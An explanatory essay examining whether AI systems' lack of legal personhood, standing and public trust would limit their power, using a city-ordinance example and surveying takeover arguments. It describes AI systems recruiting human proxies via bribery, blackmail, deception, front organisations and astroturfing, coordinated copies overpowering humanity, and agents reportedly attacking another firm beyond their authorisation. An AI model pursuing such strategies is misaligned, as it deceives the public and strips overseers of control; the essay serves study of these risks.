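# The legitimacy deficit of AI systems in law and politics

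## What the legitimacy deficit is and why it matters to the debate on AI power

The legitimacy deficit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its lack of legal personhood, legal standing and public trust. An AI system today cannot sue, vote or hold office in its own name, and it cannot count on people to accept it as a rightful participant in public affairs. This matters to the debate over whether AI systems much more capable than people could come to hold power over them, because much of the power in modern societies is exercised through courts, legislatures, agencies and elections, where the outcome depends on whom other people accept as a party, an office-holder or a winner. It is an open question whether a very capable AI could succeed in these settings, either openly or through people and organisations acting for it.

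Games illustrate the difficulty. The rules of chess and Go provide for two players and define what counts as a win. Once a program is playing, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks a machine should be allowed to play. But people still decide which games a program can enter, and tournament organisers ban chess programs from human events because the programs are too strong.

In a court, a council or an election, people decide who may take part and who has won, and in choosing the winner they usually take into account what they think of the participants. A legitimacy contest is a dispute of this kind, whose outcome depends on whom a court, legislature, agency or public accepts as a rightful participant or winner. An AI far better than any lawyer at legal argument gains nothing from that skill in a court that will not hear it, unless a lawyer presents the argument. Much of the disagreement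 over AI power is about this exception, in which an AI's skill takes effect through a person the court accepts.

### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy is the acceptance by others that an actor is entitled to take part, decide or be obeyed, as distinct from the actor's power to force the result. The distinction owes most to the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that an actor can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Authority is narrower, and exists where a group will probably obey someone's commands, submits at least partly of its own will, and normally believes that the person has a right to give them. Weber excluded mere superiority from this definition, including "skill in sport or in discussion", since a brilliant debater may get her way without anyone owing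 her obedience. Those two examples fit AI rather well.

Weber distinguished claims to authority based on law, tradition and charisma. Law matters most here, because modern courts, councils and agencies rest on it. People who accept legal authority obey an impersonal order, and they obey an official only within the scope of the office. An AI without an office cannot claim this kind of authority, however good its judgement. Weber associated charisma with prophets and war heroes, but he made it depend on how followers regard a leader and on whether the leader keeps succeeding. Applying that to software is a stretch, though a system with a long record of being right might attract something similar.

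An AI that paid people to act for it might have trouble doing without legitimacy. Weber allowed that a ruler with a loyal staff and helpless subjects can drop even the pretence of it. But that ruler still needs the staff, and Weber thought the arrangement was relatively unstable when only material interest bound the staff to the ruler, which is how the AI's staff would start out.

Later theorists asked what the acceptance consists of. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a synthesis of research on organisations, distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval of the actor as right or proper, and cognitive legitimacy on the actor being easy to understand and taken for granted. An actor can have one kind without another. A household whose bills would fall might support an AI's proposal on pragmatic grounds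 and still think it wrong for a machine to lobby. Cognitive legitimacy looks hard to build quickly, since people take for granted only what they already know. That explains the appeal of a front organisation, a body that presents itself as independent while serving a backer it does not disclose. It might call itself a "residents' association", for example, because people know what those are and seldom inspect them.

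*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, lists sources of acceptance that include the state with its regulators and judges, the professions, licensing boards, the media and public opinion. It distinguishes between organisations that people accept without thinking, those recently examined and found proper, and those whose legitimacy is under debate or gone. An actor can therefore be accepted for years and lose that acceptance once people start asking questions, a risk that any hidden backer runs.

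Two of their examples have opposite implications for AI. Many people who happily buy state lottery tickets would never bet with an illegal bookmaker, even at much better odds, because they reject whoever is making the offer. Early motor cars, however, won acceptance partly by finishing and winning endurance races, so performance in a contest can build legitimacy that an unfamiliar machine lacks at first. Neither example involves an AI. The cars also had companies behind them, and the public had only to accept them as products, not as parties that could bring lawsuits.

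The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, described legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to feel they ought to defer to its decisions, so that they follow them voluntarily. Much of that feeling comes from fair procedure, which means, roughly, a chance to be heard, consistent rules, respectful treatment and a decision-maker whose motives people trust. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviewed research going back to the 1970s and found strong support for the idea that citizens care enormously about how authorities reach a decision, even when it goes against them. He called this a double-edged sword, because people who feel well treated are also easier to manipulate. The research concerned human authorities, but if the finding carries over to machines, an AI could earn some deference by deciding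 fairly, and perhaps also by convincingly appearing to do so. Trust in its motives may be the hardest part of fair procedure for an AI to earn.

### Personhood, standing and trust

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, explain that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They find that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts normally hold a subject responsible, such as a manufacturer or an owner.

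A legal person need not be human. The law recognises human beings as persons because of what they are, but it creates companies and could abolish them. Several countries have also created legal persons for rivers, but Alexander and colleagues point out that the person in such a case is an organisation with human members and duties towards the river, while the river itself remains an object. Lawmakers can therefore extend the category, as they did for companies, but so far every extension has included people.

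Legal standing is the right to bring a particular case before a court, and it requires a recognised party with a recognised injury. Being named in a case does not confer standing. *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) names the wine as a party, but the casks had no standing. This form of case simply lets a court settle claims to goods when the owner is absent or unknown.

Public trust is the public's willingness to rely on what an actor says and does. An actor does not gain it just by holding office, and lawmakers cannot require people to give it.

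Legal personhood, standing and public trust can each be absent while the other two are present. A popular foreign company is a legal person and has public trust, but it has no standing to challenge an ordinance that does not affect it. A tobacco company is a legal person and often has standing to challenge a law that costs it money, but few people trust it. Personhood is the hardest of the three to remove on its own, because a court needs somebody to recognise as a party. British trade unions are not corporate bodies, yet statute lets them sue in their own names, however much the public trusts them. They are a special case, with human members behind them. An AI without personhood normally lacks standing too, but trust in it can rise or fall separately. Drivers already rely on navigation software that has no rights, and a legislature could make an AI a legal person without changing how much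 the public trusts it.

### A worked example: the city ordinance

Suppose a city council is about to adopt an ordinance that caps the electricity data centres may draw at night. An AI system running in one of those data centres has the goal of getting the council to drop the ordinance. The AI acts in its own name rather than through a person. Local rules differ, so what follows is the general pattern in a country like the United States.

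Only council members vote on the ordinance, and only registered human voters elect the members. The law bars the AI from both votes, but it does not stop the council from using text the AI wrote. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), a study of the legal roles that AI agents may take on, cites a Brazilian city that used AI in 2023 to draft a law about water meters. The AI's text became law because people entitled to enact it did so.

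Custom is the main obstacle to an AI testifying at a public hearing. Few cities wrote their public comment rules with software in mind, and a clerk may well file an emailed comment regardless of who sent it. But council members read comments largely as a sign of what their voters want. A comment signed by an AI is no evidence of that, so they can ignore it without political consequences. They might read the same comment differently if it arrived under a resident's name, at least until someone discovered that an AI wrote it.

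The law bars an AI from signing a petition that has legal force, such as one to put an ordinance to a referendum, because officials count only the signatures of eligible voters. Informal petitions have no such restriction, and an AI could write one and send it to every household in a city. Signatures from ten thousand residents would impress the city council, but the AI's signature would add nothing.

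**Suing.** The AI cannot sue either, because it is not a legal person and so cannot be a party, and a court would not treat the loss of its electricity as an injury to it. The company that owns the data centre is a legal person and the cap costs it money, so it can sue for its own reasons, and the AI benefits if it does. In that role the company is an allied firm, a company with its own standing and interests whose lobbying or litigation also serves an AI system. Kolt mentions that AI agents could also enlist human agents, and notes that websites already offer people for hire to AI agents. A hired person would still need an injury of their own, or a client who had one, before a court would hear the case.

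The AI is free to publish an argument against the ordinance. It doesn't need standing to do so, because no official has to admit the author before people can read the article. But the AI has no right to publish, because it is an object and objects hold no rights. If the website's owner deletes the article, the AI has no complaint of its own to bring, and in practice some person or company must hold the account. The article also doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, so it has the kind of influence that Weber declined to call authority.

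That influence may be enough, though. If the argument persuades council members, voters, lawyers or the data centre's owners, those with votes or standing can use them, and the AI needs neither. The legal bars that keep an AI out of a role do much less to keep its reasoning out of the decision. How much less depends on whether readers discount an argument once they know it came from an AI, which the law does not settle.

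### Tool, delegate and principal

The example assumed an AI with a goal of its own, which is the rarest case in the evidence. Two more familiar cases look much the same to the council, which might receive the same letter in all three. If the data centre's owner asks an AI to write a letter opposing the cap, the AI is a tool carrying out a person's instructions. If the owner tells it to get the ordinance dropped, and the AI decides for itself to commission a poll, write to the neighbours and prepare a lawsuit, it is a delegate choosing the means to a person's goal. If nobody asked and the AI sets out to stop the cap for a goal of its own, it is a principal.

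Kolt describes a start-up founder who delegates market research, prototype design and the preparation of an investor pitch to a group of AI agents, which no human supervises after the first instructions. If the agents break a website's terms of use or overstate the company's prospects, as they may, it is hard to say how far the founder is responsible for conduct he neither ordered nor saw. Even so, the founder is an identifiable person with a bank account and the right to go to court.

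Nearly all the evidence on AI in law and politics comes from systems with a person behind them. Researchers have mostly studied AI as a tool, and more recently as a delegate, serving human ends. The legitimacy deficit hardly shows in those settings because the person supplies the standing and often the trust. A finding that an AI-written letter sways a legislator is good evidence that the text is persuasive, but weaker evidence about an AI acting as a principal, pursuing its own ends. Such an AI would have to recruit its own backers and keep them when they learned they were working for an AI. The evidence could also understate what an AI principal could do, since the systems in past studies were less capable than the ones the debate is about.

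Opinions differ on how much the deficit would limit a very capable AI acting as a principal. The AI researcher Katja Grace has argued that it would hold the AI back, because many contests that the AI might otherwise win through its abilities depend on rights and acceptance it does not have. Others think the deficit would matter little, because an AI could act through people, front organisations and allied firms that already have the standing and trust it lacks. A third view is that an AI could win recognition in its own name by doing good enough work. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Kolt quotes, argues similarly that we should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beats human judges at writing persuasive opinions.

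## The view that the deficit would hold an AI back

The idea that a lack of rights and acceptance would hold an AI back comes mainly from critics of a broader argument about AI catastrophe. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs that argument in three steps: very capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, most of those goals will be bad for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gathering power and resources. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) She finds gaps in every step, but her objections to the third are the most relevant here because that step assumes that greater intelligence eventually brings greater power.

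### Power depends on a place in society

Grace starts by explaining where human power comes from. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power has little to do with his own intelligence and comes from knowledge that other people saved up, and from banks and communications that let huge numbers of people coordinate.

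She acknowledges that this alone would not hold an AI back, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing the shared stock of knowledge and at coordinating. But how much people can draw from their society varies enormously, depending on whether anyone employs them, pays them or listens to them, and on whether they are a citizen or the president. If an AI's power also comes largely from dealing with society, it depends on what people let the AI do, and they may allow very little. An AI without legal rights would be at a disadvantage in trade and politics, and would struggle to save resources if its earnings went to its owner. She concedes that an AI hired to write advertisements could do the job well and still slip in something that serves its own goals.

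She then lists what helps in gaining power besides intelligence: money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and not facing discrimination. The catastrophe argument assumes that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh a shortage of all these, and she knows of no reason to think so. If Charlotte is more intelligent than David but David has more of everything else, it doesn't follow that Charlotte will gain on him over time. An AI that begins with no money, rights or friends is in Charlotte's position.

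Most of her evidence is about people. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, "isn't a major force in the world". She uses chess to answer the possible objection that people are too alike in ability for such comparisons to show much. The gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800, so people differ a great deal by that measure.

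The earnings figures are useful here because everyone in them can already own property, vote and sue. If extra intelligence gives people with full rights only a modest advantage, it is hard to see why it would give a larger one to a system with no rights. But the figures describe typical people within the human range of intelligence, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

Grace also describes the world she would expect if she is right. In that world, AI systems strive for various things, but they own nothing, cannot vote, are not paid, and almost nobody gives them weight in decisions. Yet they are very persuasive and nobody can stop them from talking, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly give them power, moved by claims that AI systems are an oppressed minority who suffer. The main safeguard is a widespread understanding that the systems want power for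 pointless ends. Public distrust matters more than the law in this scenario, because people who stopped distrusting the systems could have the law changed.

She concedes that, if nothing else changes, AI systems might take power in the long run as they grow more capable. She also calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Her argument therefore supports the view that the deficit would make taking power slower and harder for an AI, though it might still succeed.

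### From distrusted employees to distrusted politicians

Grace's section on trust is only about jobs. She argues that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A system with slightly wrong goals does slightly worse work, and even a system with the right goals is a risky choice for an employer who cannot check them. Employers will often prefer people with ordinary tools if they do nearly as well. She adds that a large enough advantage in performance could still make the AI worth the risk.

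Distrust of AI could last longer among voters than among employers. An employer who turns away a superb AI loses money, but a voter who does so loses almost nothing, because a single vote hardly ever changes the result. Tyler's finding that people judge human authorities partly by their motives also gives some support to the view that distrust would hold an AI back.

But a good deal of politics doesn't require trust. Council members can check an argument against the data-centre ordinance without trusting whoever wrote it, whereas they would have to take an AI judge's impartiality largely on faith. The extension is therefore more convincing for offices and binding decisions than for arguments that people can check for themselves.

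### Capability without power

*AI as Normal Technology* reaches a similar position by a different argument. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate, so they use "capability" and "power" instead, defining power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But people would lose control only if capability led to power and power then led to loss of control.

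People who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that a capable system can be kept from power, so they work on giving it goals that won't turn it against us. Narayanan and Kapoor instead try to keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Their methods include audits, continuous monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a safety limit, and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a program access only to what its task requires. Denying an AI the right to sue or hold office resembles least privilege, though Narayanan and Kapoor argue on engineering grounds. They also define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which includes actions that don't depend on legitimacy. An AI that shut down an electricity grid would be exercising power in this sense without needing anyone's acceptance.

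Both men have since defended the idea. In an interview with the podcast *Hard Fork*, part of which appears in *AI normal technology* (2025), Narayanan said that power belongs to an AI system together with its environment, "and that environment is something that we control". Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that many of the limits on AI power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI cannot escape them by improving its own design. The words in brackets make part of the claim a recommendation, and the two men accept this, calling their view as much a prescription as a prediction. In a footnote, they admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves recursively, each version building a better one.

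Critics have mostly objected to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI may spread slowly, especially where safety is critical, but argues that it could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. A year after the original essay, Thompson (2026) still treated the issue as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Slow change benefits legitimacy by giving courts and legislatures time to decide what they will allow, though it doesn't determine what they will decide.

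Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, a research group, objects to an earlier step in the argument. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person, an illusion that distracts from the real work of governing digital technology. The argument goes back to a white paper summarised in the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024). Mueller thinks that fears of AGI rest on a flawed idea of general intelligence in machines and on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in them. He also rejects the assumption that a machine better at calculating would gain unlimited power over resources and institutions as a result.

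Only his last objection bears on legitimacy. A separate post from the Internet Governance Project makes a related point by ranking kinds of control. According to the post, digital technology can greatly extend what an organisation controls, but it has only a weak effect on the slower, more indirect control that institutions exercise, and "does not magically overcome its limitations"; faster computers, for example, do not make a legislature agree sooner.

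Mueller's charge of anthropomorphism looks weaker than it did in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* acknowledges that AI agents can act beyond their assigned tasks, as the company's own agents showed in July 2026 when they attacked another firm, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. But an agent that overreaches in this way may still be serving an assignment, which makes it a delegate rather than a principal. The agents also broke into computers, which did not require anyone's acceptance. Mueller's doubts about institutions could therefore be right even if he is wrong about machines.

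### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out the case in exactly this form, but together they supply the parts of it:

1. Courts, legislatures, agencies and electorates decide who takes part in their decisions.
2. They can refuse to admit an AI.
3. Refusing costs them little.
4. The people who oppose the AI have AI help too, so its skill gives it only a small advantage.

If all of this holds, an AI would gain little in a legitimacy contest from being more intelligent than its opponents.

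Institutions certainly control formal roles, as in the case of the city ordinance, but they have far less control over influence, as Grace's worry about persuasive AI systems shows. A lack of standing also constrains only an actor that must appear in person, and people who think an AI would act through others base their argument on this. Control over participation is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI that wants recognition as a party or an official, but a much smaller one to an AI that only wants to get rid of the ordinance.

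The power to refuse an AI depends partly on knowing who is asking. Courts ask who the parties are, but a council may not check who sent it an email. The power also depends on people remaining willing to refuse, and the history of corporations gives some reason to doubt that they will. Grace points out that the catastrophe argument would apply almost word for word to corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people mostly keep them under control. That is reassuring about control, but lawmakers also made corporations legal persons. Being a machine may therefore not permanently bar an AI from legal personhood, unless the human members behind every company turn out to be essential.

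Whether people would keep refusing depends on how persuasive AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They complained that earlier tests asked too little of participants, at most giving a £20 bonus to charity. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026).

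That makes it hard to believe that human persuaders are already near the limit. It doesn't refute the narrower prediction, since people often give to charity gladly, but that prediction may offer little protection. Most people would lose nothing they would notice by voting to give AI systems some legal right, and doing so might feel generous. However, the AI in those experiments was serving researchers' ends, and an audience might be less receptive to an AI arguing for itself.

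### When refusal becomes expensive

At present a council loses nothing by ignoring an AI's objection to its ordinance. This could change if the city came to rely on AI to plan its electricity, process its permits and draft its laws. In an abstract that appears in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that even incremental gains in AI capability, with no coordinated bid for power, pose a substantial risk that humans will eventually lose their influence. For the city, the danger is that no one on the staff could still do the work without the AI or tell whether it was right.

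Even then, the council could deny the AI a vote as easily as before, just as cities depend completely on their water pumps without giving them one. But rejecting the AI's advice would become harder. Narayanan and Kapoor see a version of this problem. They warn that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, the reviewer tends to approve actions without scrutiny, or the arrangement loses out to a less safe competitor. They would rely on audits and monitoring instead, and they expect market forces to provide most of the pressure to control AI well, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. A city council has no competitor to lose customers to, so that pressure would be weaker in the institutions that decide legitimacy contests.

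However, institutions often resist change even when doing so is expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology at enormous expense. The same inertia might keep AI out of formal roles long after it had become convenient to include it.

Inertia does less to limit everyday use, which needs no change in the rules. The same essay cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. According to the essay, malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation have prevented widespread irresponsible use. The figures are old by the standards of AI and concern a tool used by people, but they show that a profession can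 adopt AI widely without handing over its decisions.

### Opponents with AI of their own

An AI in a legal or political contest would probably face humans who also use AI. Grace calls "human level capability" a moving target, since an AI agent making art would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 using AI image tools. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people using AI.

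Grace allows that an AI agent might keep some advantages over a person with AI tools. Developers might be unable to build an equivalent tool that isn't itself an agent. An agent also keeps the final goal in view at every step, while a tool handles its own part of the job. And an ability inside one's own mind is handier than a tool, as mental arithmetic is handier than a calculator. That convenience helps with quick, minor tasks, but people making a large financial decision have time to use a calculator. Lawsuits and ordinances usually take months, so the residents' lawyers would have time to consult an AI of their own.

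If both sides get better help, the outcome may not change. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally good virtual defence lawyers, with everything as it was before. The follow-up essay makes a similar point about existing legal services, where competition is so strong that gains from AI feed an arms race with little benefit to society. This supports the premise as long as the two sides have comparable systems. A residents' group using a cheap chatbot against the best AI in the world would be in a different position. Most of what we know about people with AI tools comes from cases where no such AI was working against them.

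The residents' AI also has to be loyal to them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a human partnered with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it, but they think chess is unusual because speed matters so much there. If legal strategy did turn out like chess, the residents would be following their AI's advice without being able to judge it, and their side would be only as reliable as the AI's goals. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic introduces the paper *Control Inversion* with this kind of worry, that AI systems will ultimately absorb power from humans rather than grant it to them (Clark, 2025). OpenAI also reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not authorised. But those were one company's agents, and what they did is very different from AI advisers on opposite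 sides of a lawsuit colluding against their clients.

But the residents already have the votes, so their AI wouldn't need to be as good as their opponent's. It would only need to help them find the flaws in the opponent's argument before the next council election.

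## The view that an AI would act through people and organisations

The residents' votes protect them only if they vote in their own interest, and people regularly lend their names, time and votes to causes that someone else thought up. An AI that cannot sue or vote could therefore look for a human proxy, a person who acts on its behalf in an institution. The proxy might be hired, persuaded or unaware of the role. On this view, the legitimacy deficit would be a nuisance to a very capable AI, much as needing a local lawyer is to a foreign company.

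### Human helpers in the case for AI takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he described several "cognitive superpowers", including social manipulation, that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging the courses of action the AI wants. An AI that lacked this skill but was good at AI research might build it for itself. A participant in the same reading group pointed out the reverse, that a persuasive enough AI could get human AI researchers to help it.

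Assuming that an AI has a superpower for winning support rules out the possibility that it is brilliant but bad with people. But a superpower is an ability far beyond the human level, so such an AI would win support almost by definition, and it remains an open question whether anything could be that persuasive. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the argument, the AI can bring any resources on earth, "including humans", under its control. People are harder to control than stolen servers, though, because they might hear a rumour about who they are working for and call a journalist.

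In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog *Cold Takes*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumed AI systems only about as capable as people and asked what would happen if, for whatever reason, they worked together against humanity. His argument depends on how many of them there could be. He supposed that training the first such system would take about 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy would take about 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use it to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

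None of those copies would be a legal person. In Karnofsky's scenario, they recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, for example that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their allies better. The allies would acquire property and rent computers for the AIs. All this would "officially be human property", so the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger or respond to it. Karnofsky does not discuss legitimacy, but he describes a way around the lack of legal personhood.

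He also uses "defeat" literally, to mean that people are killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. The AIs would need human allies only until they had gained overwhelming force. His essay is therefore a good argument against relying on the legitimacy deficit for protection, but a weaker argument that an AI could keep winning in courts and councils, where the losers can appeal, organise and vote again.

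Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, think it could easily get people to help it. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Their most interesting example is of an AI gaining support by accident. When OpenAI turned off ChatGPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, many of those users demanded it back, which surprised several of the company's researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a smart AI could do if it were trying to get such a response.

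The episode shows that people can become attached enough to an AI to campaign for it without anyone recruiting them. But these were customers asking a company to keep a product they enjoyed. Opposing a city ordinance for an AI's sake would be a larger favour and would benefit them less. The crime boss is also a generous comparison, since he already has an organisation and a reputation for violence when he goes to prison. An AI starting from nothing would have to build both by exchanging messages.

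Kolt discusses AI agents hiring human helpers in the context of ordinary commercial law, where an agent might need to enforce a contract or stop a business partner from leaking secrets. One of the hiring sites he cites appeals to potential recruits with the words "AI needs your body". Such sites show that some people will take instructions from software, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people would serve an AI with goals of its own, since the people behind today's AI agents can usually go to court themselves.

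### Why a few willing people might be enough

These writers fear different things, but they all reason from the fact that institutions check the person who appears before them and seldom ask where that person's plan came from. A court checks whether a plaintiff has standing and does not ask who thought of her argument. Council members don't have to say who changed their minds. These institutions could hardly work otherwise, since politicians read speeches that other people wrote, and lawyers make points their clients would never have thought of. An AI's skill can therefore be used in a lawsuit or political dispute through anyone entitled to take part.

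The argument also needs some people who will take the AI's money or accept its reasoning, but only a few. Grace assumes that people in general will decline to give AI systems rights, pay or weight in decisions, and she may be right, but a lawsuit needs only one plaintiff. If the ordinance harms a hundred businesses and ninety-nine reject the AI's plan, the hundredth can still sue the city. The AI would need support from a majority of a small group to win a council vote, and from a majority of everyone who votes to win an election. Widespread distrust should therefore hinder an AI much more in elections than in court.

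Finally, people may help an AI without knowing it. The AIs Karnofsky describes work with both allies and unwitting people. A consultant who receives a polite email and a prompt payment may never wonder whether his client is human, and distrust of AI won't deter him if he doesn't know an AI is involved. This is the strongest reply to the claim that public distrust would hold an AI back, but relying on secrecy is also the riskiest approach for the AI, because the arrangement may end if the secret is discovered.

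An AI could act through people who have the personhood, standing and trust it lacks, but it would not acquire these things itself. If it relied on a human plaintiff to bring a lawsuit, for example, she could settle or drop the case whenever she liked, and the AI would have no right to object.

Karnofsky's numbers suggest that the proxies would have little to do. Hundreds of millions of AI copies could do the research and drafting, leaving a person to sign the papers and attend the hearing. That person wouldn't need to be clever, except to answer unexpected questions from council members.

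The residents would have AI help too, but Karnofsky doubts that this would balance the two sides. He argues that if AI systems will coordinate with one another against people, which he acknowledges is an assumption, what matters is the total strength of AIs against that of humans, however many companies and governments own the systems. Kolt's less dramatic concern is that AI agents are likely to run on a handful of underlying models and so share their values and quirks. The company's legal adviser and the residents' adviser might be the same model under two brand names. Even if the two did not coordinate, the residents' adviser could easily miss whatever the company's adviser had missed.

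### What different proxies supply

A person hired by an AI can sign documents, open accounts and attend council meetings without believing in the cause. But they make a poor witness, because if a council member asks why they care about data centres, they must either lie or give an embarrassing answer.

A sincere supporter thinks the cap is a mistake, or is fond of the AI, and will defend her view unpaid and under questioning. The danger imagined in the discussion of *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post, is that several talented people become attached to a likeable, not necessarily clever AI. They might take on difficult tasks for it without being asked. The same discussion distinguishes this appeal from skill in argument, noting that Charles Manson did not build his cult through well-researched debate. Experiments in which AI beats champion debaters may therefore be weak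 evidence of how well it could inspire devotion.

A supporter who opposes the cap because of a good argument holds that opinion as her own, and may well keep it after learning that an AI wrote the argument. The drawback for the AI is that, for the same reason, she won't automatically support its next request. A follower devoted to the AI would be more obedient, though perhaps less convincing to her neighbours.

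*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes how winning such support might become a strategy. While AI can strongly influence what people believe but cannot yet safely seize physical infrastructure, an AI with bad goals would do best to soften opposition by building broad human support, and to pursue those goals directly only later. The post presents this as a serious threat but does not claim that its particular scenarios are the most likely. If it is right, the lack of public trust could be the first part of the deficit to disappear, well before any court or council had to decide anything.

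A front organisation can make a single author, human or artificial, look like a crowd of voters, which gives that author much more influence with a council. This is usually called astroturfing, or making a campaign run by a few look like spontaneous support from many. A fake "residents' association" might frighten a council that expects a close election. But its imaginary members cannot vote, and a council member could expose the deception by asking to meet some of them.

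An allied firm, such as the data centre's owner, gives the AI standing and money. Unlike the other proxies, it acts on its own behalf.

### Disloyalty, exposure and cost

If an AI can bribe someone, its opponents can too. The AI would also struggle to hold a helper to a bargain. Karnofsky observes that an AI could sign an agreement and transfer money itself if it found people willing to deal with it. But if such a person took the money and did nothing, the AI would have no standing to sue him, and would need another human proxy to pursue him. Blackmail doesn't depend on a court, but it gives the victim a strong reason to go to the police. If the AI instead promises good treatment once AIs are in charge, a helper who believes it will be powerful enough to deliver should also see that nobody will then be able to make it do so.

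Exposure is the later discovery that an AI, or an undisclosed backer, was behind something presented as human or independent. An AI would risk exposure whether or not it told its helpers the truth. Any helper who knew could reveal it, so each new recruit told the truth would add to the risk. Helpers who didn't know couldn't reveal it deliberately, but they might feel cheated when they found out and become useful witnesses for the AI's opponents.

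A single lawsuit might need one plaintiff and a lawyer, while a national campaign needs thousands of people who expect pay or attention. Karnofsky's AIs could earn money, and a system that can run millions of conversations at once could easily provide attention. Convinced supporters might therefore cost an AI less than hired ones. But involving so many people would still increase the risk of exposure, so an AI trying to win an election through proxies would be in a much weaker position than one trying to win a single case.

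### Firms that need no recruiting

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that does not depend on an AI recruiting people or keeping secrets. It starts from the claim that economies and states serve human interests for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and states need people to do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably content. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

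If AI replaced most human labour, people would lose wages and, with them, much of their say over what the economy produces. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to answer to taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits might be in a similar position.

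In this scenario, people would still have every vote and hold every office. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. The legitimacy deficit could remain as it is today and make very little difference.

In this argument, firms exert most of the political influence. A company that profits from replacing people with AI has a reason to seek rules that allow it, and its profits help pay for the lobbying. Successful lobbying brings more profit, which funds more lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes. They note that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation, and that governments are reluctant to fall behind rival countries. The result could come about "simply by individuals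 and institutions following their local incentives", without a plot or even goal-directed action by AI systems.

In the city, local firms that rent computing power might support the data centre owner's lawsuit against the cap, and officials who use AI to process permits might warn of delays. The council might then give in without anyone having been deceived. The objections about disloyalty, exposure and cost would no longer apply, because the firms owe the AI no loyalty, have no hidden backer to expose, and pay their own bills.

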